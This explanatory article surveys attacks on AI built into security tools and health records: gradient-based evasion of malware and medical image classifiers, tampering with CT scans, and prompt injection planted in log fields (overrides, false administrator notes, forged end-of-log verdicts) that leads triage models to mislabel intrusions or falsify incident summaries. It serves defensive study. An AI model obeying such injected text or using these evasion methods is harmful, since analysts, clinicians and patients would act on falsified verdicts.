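# Attacks on AI models built into security tools and electronic health records

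## How AI models are built into security tools and health records

Security teams and hospitals have more to read than their staff can manage, and now give some of it to AI models. In security, models label files as malicious or harmless, sort alerts about possible break-ins and summarise incidents. In hospitals, they read scans, write visit notes and draft replies to patients. Much of the material comes from people the organisation does not control. Security logs record intruders' requests, for example, and health records include patients' own words. An attacker who adds the right text, file or image to this material can change a model's output, and a person or program may then act on it. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning.

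### Security operations

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for intrusions and responds to them. Its central tool is the security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs and compares them with detection rules. Logs are the running records that servers, laptops and firewalls keep of their own activity. When a rule matches, the SIEM raises an alert. Analysts then triage the alerts, deciding which need attention first and which they can close.

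The rules are broad, so most alerts turn out to be harmless. Automation appeals because reviewing every alert by hand would take so many analysts. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper sponsored by the company TandemTrace, calculates that a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts, working without breaks, to give each alert ten minutes.

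Among the models used in security tools, malware classifiers came first. Developers train them on files already labelled malicious or harmless, and the classifiers then label each new file that reaches a computer. In an evasion attack, an attacker tries to alter a malicious file so that the classifier labels it harmless. Language models, which read text (and sometimes images) and generate text, came later and do work closer to an analyst's. They read an alert with the log lines around it, return a verdict with reasons, and write up the incident for colleagues. An agent is a language model that can call tools and act over several steps, so it can search the SIEM itself before it returns a verdict. Response software can then act on the verdict by disconnecting a laptop or disabling an account.

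*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of 444 security professionals surveyed used AI or machine learning tools. Only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow, and the other 43% used them outside one. The most common approach, at 38%, was to use a vendor's product without customising it. Crowley is concerned that the tools will produce fluent, confident output that nobody on the team has the expertise to challenge.

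*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM and gave language-model agents 1,247 alerts to triage, 225 of them from a real attack sequence in the recording. Five common agent designs each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. When an agent's searches returned nothing, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of attack alerts, as if the lack of results showed that no attack had occurred. A new design, in which separate agents propose, challenge and judge each verdict, missed 3.1% but sent more alerts to human analysts (18.4%, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs). All but five of the attack alerts came from early scanning of a website, so the study provides little evidence about the later stages of an intrusion. The experiment also did not include any attempts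 to deceive the model.

### Health records

An electronic health record (EHR) is the database of a patient's notes, results, medications and orders, together with the software around it. By 2024, 99% of US hospitals and 91% of physicians had adopted a certified EHR, according to *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026). Nearly everything in an EHR is protected health information (PHI), the US legal term for health data linked to an identifiable person.

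Some of the models connected to health records are classifiers that read scans or predict risk. ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology policy office, reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in or launched from the EHR in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Hospitals most often used it to predict how inpatients would fare. Decision support tools use these predictions to give clinicians warnings and suggestions while they work.

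Language models have spread faster. In a 2026 survey of executives at 120 US health systems, 75% reported using at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025 (Fierce Healthcare, *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*, 2026). Note-taking was the most common use, at 68%, usually with software that listens to the visit and drafts the note. AI was used to draft replies to patients' messages by 36%. Epic, the largest US EHR vendor, told a conference in March that more than 85% of its customers use its AI (HIT Consultant, *Epic Unveils ‘Agent Factory’ and Custom Foundation Models at HIMSS 2026*, 2026). Epic's figure counts customers who use any AI feature, so it doesn't measure how heavily they rely on it.

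AI models in health records are moving from drafting text towards taking actions. Epic's note-writing tool, released in February 2026, also suggests orders based on the conversation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. Epic's Agent Factory lets health systems build their own agents. The company also expects its billing assistant to complete coding sessions and insurance appeals independently, within limits that each organisation sets. *Prompt injection attacks* (Armitage, 2025) describes an agent in general practice that could process an incoming letter, arrange the tests the letter calls for and book the appointment.

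Such agents handle orders and results through FHIR, a standard interface for reading and writing health records. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) describes clinical agents that use it to retrieve laboratory results, record vital signs and place orders for drugs, tests and referrals. Ghafouri's experiments ran on MedAgentBench, a test environment with 300 physician-written tasks and the de-identified records of 100 patients. Its server acknowledges orders without saving them, so mistakes in the tests do not harm patients.

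### From data to action

Security tools handle alerts in much the same way that health record systems handle patients' questions. An alert might be triggered when an outsider scans a company's web server for unprotected pages, and a patient might write to the clinic to ask whether a common painkiller is safe with a new prescription.

In both security tools and health records, the model reads text that outsiders helped to write. A web server logs each request, including the address the visitor asked for and the name the visitor's software sent. The visitor chooses both and doesn't need an account. Patients need a login, but 92% of US hospitals offered secure messaging in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain*. About half let patients submit their own health data through standard software interfaces, according to ASTP. Other institutions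 also add to the record. Patel and colleagues found that in 2025, 80% of hospitals received outside records by mail or fax and 74% through national exchange networks. Where a listening tool drafts the note, anyone speaking in the room also contributes text.

Next, software assembles the model's input. It starts with standing instructions from the vendor or the organisation, and adds the alert or the patient's message. The software, or the agent itself, then retrieves related material, such as other log lines from the same machine, or the patient's medication list, recent notes and a scanned letter from another hospital. Few people can edit the standing instructions, but many more can write text that ends up in the rest of the input, sometimes months in advance. An operator may add a guardrail, a separate filter that screens the model's input or output.

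The model then generates its output, which is a verdict and an explanation for the alert, and a draft reply for the patient, perhaps with a proposed change to a prescription. No outsider types into this step directly, but the output often goes into the incident ticket or the patient's chart, where colleagues can edit it and another model may read it. At Epic's August 2026 meeting, a company vice president described its assistants, agent builder and prediction model as a single integrated system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*.

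Finally, a person or a program acts on the model's output. An analyst can reopen an alert, and an administrator can change the rules for automatic response, but Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may receive no further review. In health records, a clinician can edit or reject a draft. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that a discharge assistant prepare medication changes and a clinician approve them before the record changes.

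Approval is a weaker safeguard when the reviewer sees only the final output. Ghafouri took 38 correct runs in which an agent checked a laboratory value before placing an order, and removed the check from each. The final answers stayed the same, and the benchmark's grader accepted all 38. Language models judging the runs could not detect faults of this kind from the final answer alone, but did far better once they saw the agent's actions and the health record's responses. Clinicians have knowledge of their own to draw on, but a clinician who sees only a tidy draft also lacks evidence of what the agent did.

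### Instructions and data in one stream

A well-written conventional program keeps its commands separate from the data it works on, but a language model does not. Software breaks the whole input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token from all those before it. A vendor's instructions, a patient's message and a faxed letter all reach the model as one sequence. Labels and punctuation can mark where the letter begins, but they are also tokens in that sequence. Training makes the model likely to follow the instructions at the top, but it can still follow instructions further down.

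In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in the model's input to change the model's output or actions. The injection is direct when the attacker is the user and types it in, and indirect when it arrives in data the model reads. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so.

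David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned security engineers in December 2025 against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. SQL is the command language of many databases. In an SQL injection, a visitor types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Engineers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which passes the visitor's text to the database in a form that it can never treat as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate text from commands, and David C argues that they may never have one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, traces many of the security flaws in language-model applications to this lack of separation.

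The term prompt injection dates from 2022, when the attacker was usually the user. In February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker can also inject instructions indirectly, without access to the model, by writing something it will later retrieve. Their best-known target was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open and could be steered by hidden text on that page. They also described injections delivered by email, through images, and in stages, where a short injection makes the model fetch a longer one. The consequences they listed included data theft, false summaries and injections that copy themselves from one mailbox to the next. They demonstrated these attacks without reporting success rates, and the systems they used are long out of date. But the indirect route is the one that matters for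 logs and charts, and Goh and colleagues note that an imported clinical note could contain the same kind of instruction.

### What an attack can damage

Security engineers classify damage as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on AI the same way, but use the term "privacy" instead of "confidentiality".

| Property | In a SOC | In a health record |
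|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality: only authorised people see the data | An assistant copies a password from a log into a message to an outsider | An assistant lists every patient with an HIV diagnosis for someone with no right to know |
| Integrity: data and outputs are correct, and no unauthorised person has altered them | A triage model labels a real intrusion harmless | A summary leaves out a drug allergy |
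| Availability: the system works when people need it | Junk input ties up the triage model while real alerts wait | Repeated requests for very long reports on one scan slow the system for everyone else |

Goh and colleagues give the HIV and scan examples. A single injection can do more than one kind of damage, and the same failure can be much more serious in some cases than in others. For example, an omitted allergy matters little until someone prescribes the drug the patient is allergic to.

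### Threat models and success rates

A threat model sets out what a study or a designer assumes about the attacker's access, knowledge and goal. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attackers who can send queries to a model from those who can change the documents it will read, which is the only access indirect prompt injection requires. Other attackers can alter the model itself or corrupt its training data (data poisoning). A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's internal parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what ordinary use reveals, and a gray-box attacker falls between the two. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but they are useful for testing a system against the worst case.

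The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. Each study chooses the goal and decides what counts as an attempt, so two rates can differ for reasons unrelated to the systems' safety. For example, one team might report 90% after using the model's parameters and counting any wrong label as a success. Another might report 20% after controlling one field of a log and counting only the alerts that software closed without an analyst seeing them. A security operations center has more reason to worry about the second result, because that attack needed less access and kept alerts from reaching an analyst.

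An attacker's chance of success also rises with the number of tries. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty tries. An adaptive attacker, who sees some of the system's responses and uses them to revise later attempts, can do better.

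Measuring an attack's effect also requires subtracting the errors a model makes when no one is attacking it. The best of the five common designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed 40.4% of attack alerts without any injection. If an injection raised that to 45% on the same alerts, it would account for fewer than five percentage points. Ghafouri makes this correction by giving judges each faulty run and its correct twin separately, then subtracting the rate at which they flag the correct ones. This was necessary because judges who saw only the task and the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs as unsafe.

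## Altered files and images that fool trained classifiers

Attackers use evasion attacks against the classifiers that check files for malware or read scans. Prompt injection has no effect on these classifiers because they don't follow written instructions. The idea of evasion attacks is older than language models, and *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) traces the first formal description to a 2004 study of how spammers got past spam filters.

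### The attack as an optimisation problem

Take an input x with correct label y, and a classifier with parameters θ. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the classifier is, and it is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts θ to make the loss small. An evasion attack leaves θ alone and looks for a change d to the input that makes the loss large:

maximise L(θ, x + d, y) over all d in S

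The allowed set S contains the changes an attacker can make without defeating the purpose of the attack. For an image, S usually limits the change in each pixel to ε, a number small enough that a person sees no difference. For a program, the size of the change matters less because nobody looks at the bytes, but the program must still run and do its harm. Overwriting part of its code could break it, so attackers prefer to add bytes that the computer ignores, for example at the end of the file. This technique is called padding.

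A linear classifier shows why tiny changes to an image can fool a model. Suppose it estimates the probability of a disease from an image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a score z, and converts z to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Half the weights are +0.02 and half are −0.02. A healthy patient's image scores −2, which gives a 12% probability of disease.

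The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.02. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one. Each change adds 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 to the score, so 10,000 changes raise it by 4, from −2 to +2. The probability of disease rises to 88%. The loss, which here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to "healthy", rises from 0.13 to 2.13.

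If each pixel instead went up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.04, a hundredth as much as in the deliberate attack. In an image of only four pixels, the deliberate attack would add only 0.0016. The attack succeeds because the image has many pixels and the attacker knows which way to change each one.

Deep networks are not linear, but they contain many components that are linear over small ranges. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, give this as the usual explanation for their weakness. A white-box attacker can use the network's weights to compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats one step:

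x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α · sign(∇L)]

Each pixel's value changes by a small amount α in the harmful direction, and the projection Π brings any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back within that limit.

A black-box attacker cannot compute this gradient, but can send the target many slightly different inputs and keep the changes that help. The attacker can also train a substitute model for the same task, attack the substitute, and send the resulting input to the real target. Such attacks often transfer because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses.

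### Malware classifiers

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested how often altered malware evades MalConv, a neural network that reads a Windows program's raw bytes without running it. The test used 1,000 malicious files that MalConv detected before they were altered, so files it already missed do not inflate the results. None evaded detection when Canale appended random bytes, even 100 KB of them. Appending bytes from harmless software let at most 1% evade detection, and an attack on the header at the start of the file let 0.1% do so. Padding worked better when Canale chose the bytes using gradients computed from MalConv's weights. With this padding, 2.6% of the files evaded detection at 1 KB and 16.8% at 10 KB.

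Canale never ran the malware, so these rates assume that the altered programs still work. They usually do when the bytes are added at the end of a file. The larger obstacle for an attacker is getting the weights of the detector a company actually uses. But an attacker who has them can test every file in private and send only those that evade detection, so even a 16.8% success rate is useful.

MalConv had a more basic problem, which appeared without any attacker. Canale trained and tested it on 184,103 Windows files and measured its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. MalConv's AUC was 0.999993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless files, it detected 99.92% of the malware.

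Canale had held back one group of harmless files, built with Microsoft's toolchain, the set of programs, such as a compiler, that turns source code into a finished program. A toolchain leaves recognisable traces in the files it produces. MalConv's AUC on this group fell to 0.958, which is still fairly high, but it gave 18% of these harmless files a score above 0.999, as high as it gave to malware. Any threshold high enough to let 99% of the group through also let through all the malware. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, MalConv flagged 29.9% of the group, compared with 0.09% of harmless files from familiar toolchains.

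Despite the near-perfect score, the network relied on a shortcut. Traces of certain toolchains appeared mostly in harmless files in the training data, so a network could reduce its loss by learning to recognise the toolchain. The shortcut worked just as well on the ordinary test files because they came from the same collection. Even a simple count of how often each byte value occurs in a file achieved an AUC of 0.990. A test can expose such a shortcut only if it includes files for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

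A second model, which used file structure as well as byte statistics, still detected 99.2% of malware when tested on the unseen toolchain. But relying on file structure can also make a model fail. In Canale's training period, 65% of the macOS malware and none of the harmless programs came as universal binaries (single files that run on two kinds of processor). A model that read file headers learned this difference and reached an AUC of 0.999 in validation. In the newest two weeks of data, only 17% of the malware used the universal format. The model's AUC fell to 0.54, and it missed half the malware at a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless files. Malware authors had defeated the model by packaging their files differently, which did not require its weights or gradient.

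A learned shortcut also causes false alarms for security teams. Canale tested the classifier in a simulated company whose staff installed new software every day. It raised 1.6 to 5.3 false alarms a day when the software came from familiar toolchains, and 57 to 539 a day when it came from unfamiliar ones. Canale recommends running a structural model alongside the raw-byte one and monitoring how many alerts the threshold produces, because the AUC can stay high while the alert rate rises.

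### Medical image classifiers

Early medical demonstrations used the same mathematics. In 2018 Finlayson and colleagues trained three classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in photographs of moles. They attacked each one with 20 steps of PGD, changing no pixel by more than 0.02. For the black-box version, they built the attack on a separately trained model with the same architecture, then used it on the original classifier. They also tried a visible patch, computed to work on any image, and compared it with a patch made from a real image of the wrong class. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

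| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Pixel changes, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pixel changes, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Each classifier chose between two labels, so most of the accuracies under attack are far worse than guessing. In the last row, covering part of the image lowered accuracy somewhat, but much less than a patch computed for the attack, so obstruction alone doesn't explain the patch's effect. The black-box attacker still knew the target's architecture. This assumption is more realistic than it may seem, because most published medical classifiers at the time used one of a few standard designs.

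Hospitals and companies now often build on foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge image collections and reused for many tasks. In pathology, a foundation model converts a piece of a tissue slide into a list of numbers, and a small classifier turns those numbers into a diagnosis. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, used one model, UNI2-h, to compute a faint noise pattern, then added that pattern to images for seven models. The task was to sort tissue samples into nine classes. Accuracy fell to 12.3% for UNI2-h, about the same as guessing. It fell from 97.2% to 25.5% for Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% for Prov-GigaPath, although the attack used neither model's weights. On a separate set of tumour images, the pattern lowered accuracy by about 20%.

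An attacker with such a pattern would not need to compute a new change for each slide. Wang and colleagues designed the pattern to make the model's description of the altered image as unlike the original as possible. The resulting errors scatter across the other classes, so the pattern does not steer the model towards a chosen diagnosis. It would therefore be more useful for making a laboratory's software unreliable than for producing one particular result.

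Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, dropped the pixel limit. They passed each X-ray through a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and adjusted the text prompt that guides it until the classifier's answer changed. The attack is white-box because it follows the classifier's gradient back to the prompt. The classifiers' AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.56 on images for one condition, a partly collapsed lung, and to between 0.44 and 0.49 on a task covering 15 diseases. The method keeps successful images for evaluation, so these figures do not measure how often an attempt succeeds.

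Clinicians also read the altered X-rays, which is a stronger test than measuring image similarity. Their interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the single-disease images but only 73.8% of the multi-disease ones. In the other 26.2%, the attack may have changed which disease the image appeared to show, so a classifier that changed its output was not necessarily wrong.

Medical vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, have the same weakness. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applied PGD to these models and reduced the accuracy of those fine-tuned in the standard way to about 25% to 26%. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images paired with the correct answers, kept accuracy high under the same attack. But Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues warned that general defences of this kind reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs. Pal and colleagues also argue that protection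 against pixel noise may not carry over to generated changes. Vision-language models can also follow instructions written into an image, a form of prompt injection.

Accuracy can also fall without an attacker. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested five vision-language models on medical images degraded in 40 ways, many of them specific to medical imaging. On questions about the images, performance dropped by less than 20% for the medical models and by 54% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older general-purpose model. A hospital that notices its software making more mistakes should therefore check the scanner and the image processing before suspecting sabotage.

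### Tampering with the scan itself

An evasion attack is meant to leave the medical evidence in the image intact, so a radiologist who looks at it can catch the classifier's mistake. Tampering changes that evidence, so a radiologist who reads the image correctly still reaches the wrong diagnosis.

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) added lung cancers to CT scans and removed real ones. Their software cut a small cube out of the three-dimensional scan, blanked its centre and used a neural network to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. A network trained on cancerous growths added cancers, and another trained on tiny harmless growths removed them. Three radiologists with two to seven years of experience read 80 complete scans without knowing that some had been altered.

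When the results are counted by patient, the radiologists found cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with an added tumour. They missed it in 81 of 90 readings (90%) of scans from which the software had removed a tumour. A prize-winning cancer-screening model found cancer in all 30 scans with an added tumour and missed it in 26 of the 30 from which a tumour had been removed. The paper's summaries give a higher success rate for removal, 94% to 95.8%, and state that the screening model was fooled every time.

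The radiologists knew about the attack before a second, small trial of 20 scans, five of each kind. Even so, 60% to 70% of the added cancers and 87% to 90% of the removals deceived them, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Crude tampering was much easier to spot. When the software pasted a real tumour into a healthy scan, one radiologist identified all ten fakes but also rejected three of ten genuine scans.

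Mirsky and colleagues also checked whether an attacker could reach the scans. With a hospital's permission, they connected a small device between a CT scanner and the network and intercepted an unencrypted scan of a medical dummy. The supplier of the hospital's imaging software told them that encrypting this traffic was not common practice.

Image generators have since made some forgeries possible without specialised software. The Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study of 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. When the radiologists did not know the purpose of the study, 41% noticed on their own that some of the ChatGPT-made images were artificial. Once told the purpose, they distinguished real from artificial images with an average accuracy of 75%, and those with more years of practice did no better. Four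 language models, including the one that had made the images, scored between 57% and 85%. The radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and artificial images, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, so the fakes showed disease convincingly.

The study used whole images that depicted no particular person, and inserting one into a patient's record is a separate task. It shows that radiologists cannot reliably tell where an image came from by looking at it. A digital signature would be a better check. The scanner signs each image at capture, and the viewing software later checks that nothing has changed. The standard file format for medical images already supports signatures, but in 2019 Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital imaging system use them, and RSNA was still recommending them in 2026. A signature cannot detect a change made before capture,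 such as the computed patch stuck to a camera's lens that Finlayson and colleagues describe.

### Sabotage, fraud and easier alternatives

Someone who can alter scans inside a hospital's network can usually do simpler things, such as deleting records, swapping two patients' files or locking the whole system for ransom. Adversarial noise is therefore probably not worth the trouble for an extortionist or a saboteur. Subtle tampering has an advantage only when the attacker needs one specific false diagnosis that nobody questions. Mirsky and colleagues imagine a political candidate who withdraws from an election after a false cancer diagnosis, but few attackers have such a goal.

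Billing fraud is different because the person who submits the image already controls it. In an example from Finlayson and colleagues, an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a classifier agrees that the photograph shows melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist takes the photograph and so can alter it without breaking into a network. Deleting files or causing visible disruption would earn the dermatologist nothing. The dermatologist needs claims that look ordinary and a method of altering photographs that works hundreds of times.

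An insurer might detect the simpler fraud of sending a photograph of someone else's melanoma, because medical images can be almost as distinctive as fingerprints. It could compare each image with the patient's earlier ones or search for duplicates among past claims. Adversarial noise, by contrast, changes the classifier's answer while leaving the patient's identifying features in place. A fraudster could also use the noise only on images of borderline moles, on which specialists disagree anyway, so a human audit would prove little.

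Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that US medical fraud totaled up to $272 billion in 2011, and they describe a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. Insurers also have a financial incentive to cheat. If a rule required them to pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier confirmed the disease, an insurer could save money by altering mildly positive images so that the classifier labeled them negative.

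Doctors already adapt their claims to what insurers' software will accept. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues report that the Endocrine Society's website advised against billing for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity because insurers were likely to reject the combination. It suggested billing for the component diseases instead, and each code on such a claim is true. Using software to search for the combination of codes that pays most would be a small step beyond choosing codes by experience, and it would be an evasion attack on billing data.

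This reply shows that a motive exists, but not that attacks have occurred. In 2019 the same authors knew of no cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care, and the Berkman Klein Center (2019), where two of them worked, wrote that such attacks had yet to make a significant impact outside research. The dermatologist's scheme also works only if the insurer lets a classifier decide the claim. If a person reads the image, invisible noise has no effect, and the fraudster has to falsify the visible evidence. Image generators make that easier as well. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* warns that a claimant could turn a normal X-ray of their own chest into one that appears diseased, although the study did not test whether an insurer would accept it.

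## Text in security logs that misleads an AI analyst

A language model that triages alerts or summarises incidents reads logs as text, so an intruder can try to mislead it by putting text in those logs. Anyone who visits a website writes part of its log, including the page address and the user agent, a label that normally names the browser. A failed login adds the attempted username.

In most indirect prompt injections, the attacker plants text in a document or web page and has to wait for someone to retrieve it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that with logs, the defender's own systems collect the text, and the request that attempts the break-in can also carry a message for the model. A security team cannot simply discard the log fields that hold this text, because they contain the evidence of the attack. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes an agent that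 investigates visits to decoy cloud storage. The paper acknowledges that intruders write part of the agent's logs but does not build a defence against this.

### From web server to incident summary

Suppose an intruder tests a company's website for SQL injection weaknesses. The page address in the request contains a fragment of a database command, and the user agent field contains a sentence meant for any AI model that reads the log. The server rejects the request but still logs it. The intruder wrote everything in that log line except the time, the network address the request came from and the status code, which the server added.

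A collector sends the log line to the SIEM, where a parser splits it into named fields. The parser may shorten long values or convert characters, which can damage the injected text. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, catalogues the attacker-written fields that survive parsing in a production SIEM and tests which ones could steer the agents that read them. The effects it lists include suppressed detections, decoy investigations and tool calls chosen by the attacker.

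Next, a detection rule recognises the database command and raises an alert, and the alert sends the model the log line along with the intruder's sentence. If an analyst asks a question instead, software searches the stored logs, and the injected text affects the model only if the search returns it.

Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* examined this search step in 2,250 runs with five small open models. The injected text was meant to make the models list an attacker's email address as the incident contact in the summary. When the system held ten log entries, one of them poisoned, the attack succeeded in 60.4% of runs. With 100 entries, the search never returned the poisoned one, so the attack always failed. With 50 entries, the search returned it every time and the attack still failed, so retrieval alone does not explain the difference in success rates. A large volume of logs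 is poor protection anyway, because analysts often narrow a search to a few suspicious entries.

Finally, the model writes a summary for the incident ticket. In *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, the security company LevelBlue demonstrated an attack that falsifies this summary. The injected text was an instruction to replace the sender's network address with a different one and not to mention the change. One model complied when the text was in the user agent or the page address, and a second complied when it was in a login name. The summaries otherwise looked normal, so an analyst relying on them might have investigated or blocked the wrong machine.

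LevelBlue published individual outputs from two unnamed models but no success rates, and its prompt did not warn the models about untrusted text. This attack also has a simple remedy, because the server records the true address itself and software can copy it from the log into the ticket without involving the model.

### Commands, false authority and forged structure

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often such text works on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Their attacker can send traffic to public services but has no account and does not know the model's prompt. They generated logs modelled on two public datasets and used 200 per condition, 120 malicious and 80 harmless. To each malicious log they added one of four kinds of text:

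- A direct override tells the model to ignore its instructions and call the entry harmless.
- False authority, which they call persona hijack, is a note supposedly from a SOC administrator or team lead who has cleared the entry.
- Forged structure, or context manipulation, imitates the end of the log and adds what looks like a finished verdict.
- Obfuscated text is an override made to look like encoded data.

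The model's task was to label each log, summarise it or recommend a response. An attack succeeded if the model labelled a malicious log harmless or advised no action. A summary counted as corrupted if the model accepted the injected instruction, omitted the attack or judged the activity harmless despite contrary evidence in the log.

Pandey and Bhujang ran each task with no defence and then with each of three defences. The first, labelled fields, puts tags around each value and adds a notice to the model that the contents are untrusted data. The second, a keyword filter, keeps the labelled fields and also blanks out suspicious phrases. The third, fixed output, uses the labelled fields without the filter and restricts the answer to a short list of labels or prewritten sentences.

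Direct overrides never got a malicious log labelled harmless, and they succeeded at most 15% of the time in the other two tasks. Obfuscated text never worked. The table gives the success rates of the other two kinds of attack.

| Task and injected text | No defence | Labelled fields | Keyword filter | Fixed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
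| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Response, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The margins of error are about 7 to 9 percentage points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The rise from 15% to 33% in the first row is less likely to be. Restricting the model's output to a few labels doesn't stop it from reading the forged note, and Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the note sways more decisions under this restriction.

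Across all tasks and all four kinds of text, the attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed output. This average makes the defence look stronger than it is, because two of the four kinds hardly ever work and an informed attacker would avoid them. For the other two, false authority and forged structure, the average fell from about 50% to just under 25%.

Summaries did worst partly because writing one involves more decisions, such as what to include and how serious to make it sound, and injected text can affect each of them. In one example, a log contained an obvious SQL injection, but the model described it as routine application traffic after reading a forged end-of-log marker and verdict. Most corrupted summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, so a monitor that searches summaries for an explicit "benign"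 label would miss nearly all of them. The scoring also contributed to the gap, since a summary could fail in several ways and a label in only one.

The study is limited by its single old model and synthetic logs. All 48 conditions also contained injected text, so the results do not show how many errors the model would have made without it. The attacker could not revise the text after seeing the output, and the model had no tools, unlike the agents in *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), some of which ran commands planted in logs.

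Results like these can also go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier published findings. It predicted that direct overrides would hide 92% of malicious logs with no defence in place, but the real figure was zero.

### Newer models and conflicting results

*StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) tested four more recent models: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3-32B. The models did worst at triage. With no defence, they gave the wrong severity to between 27% and 56% of alerts containing injected text, but only 8% to 23% of summaries failed. This reverses Pandey and Bhujang's ranking, although scoring again explains part of the difference, because a summary passed if it covered half of the required points, while a severity label had to be exactly right.

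Many of the triage errors were unrelated to the injection. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the wrong severity to 53% of the attacked alerts, but only 22% of the attacked alerts went from a correct rating to a wrong one when the text was added. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 27% and 25%, so the attack caused almost all of its errors.

Filtering out suspicious text made triage worse for all four models. Claude Opus 4.5's error rate rose from 53% to 73%, probably because the filter also removed useful evidence. A fixed rule that set the severity whenever the evidence matched certain patterns worked much better. Together, the rule and the filter reduced error rates to between 5% and 13%. But Dai and Guerra-Manzanares wrote the rule by hand for the kinds of incident in their tests, and their attackers did not adapt to it.

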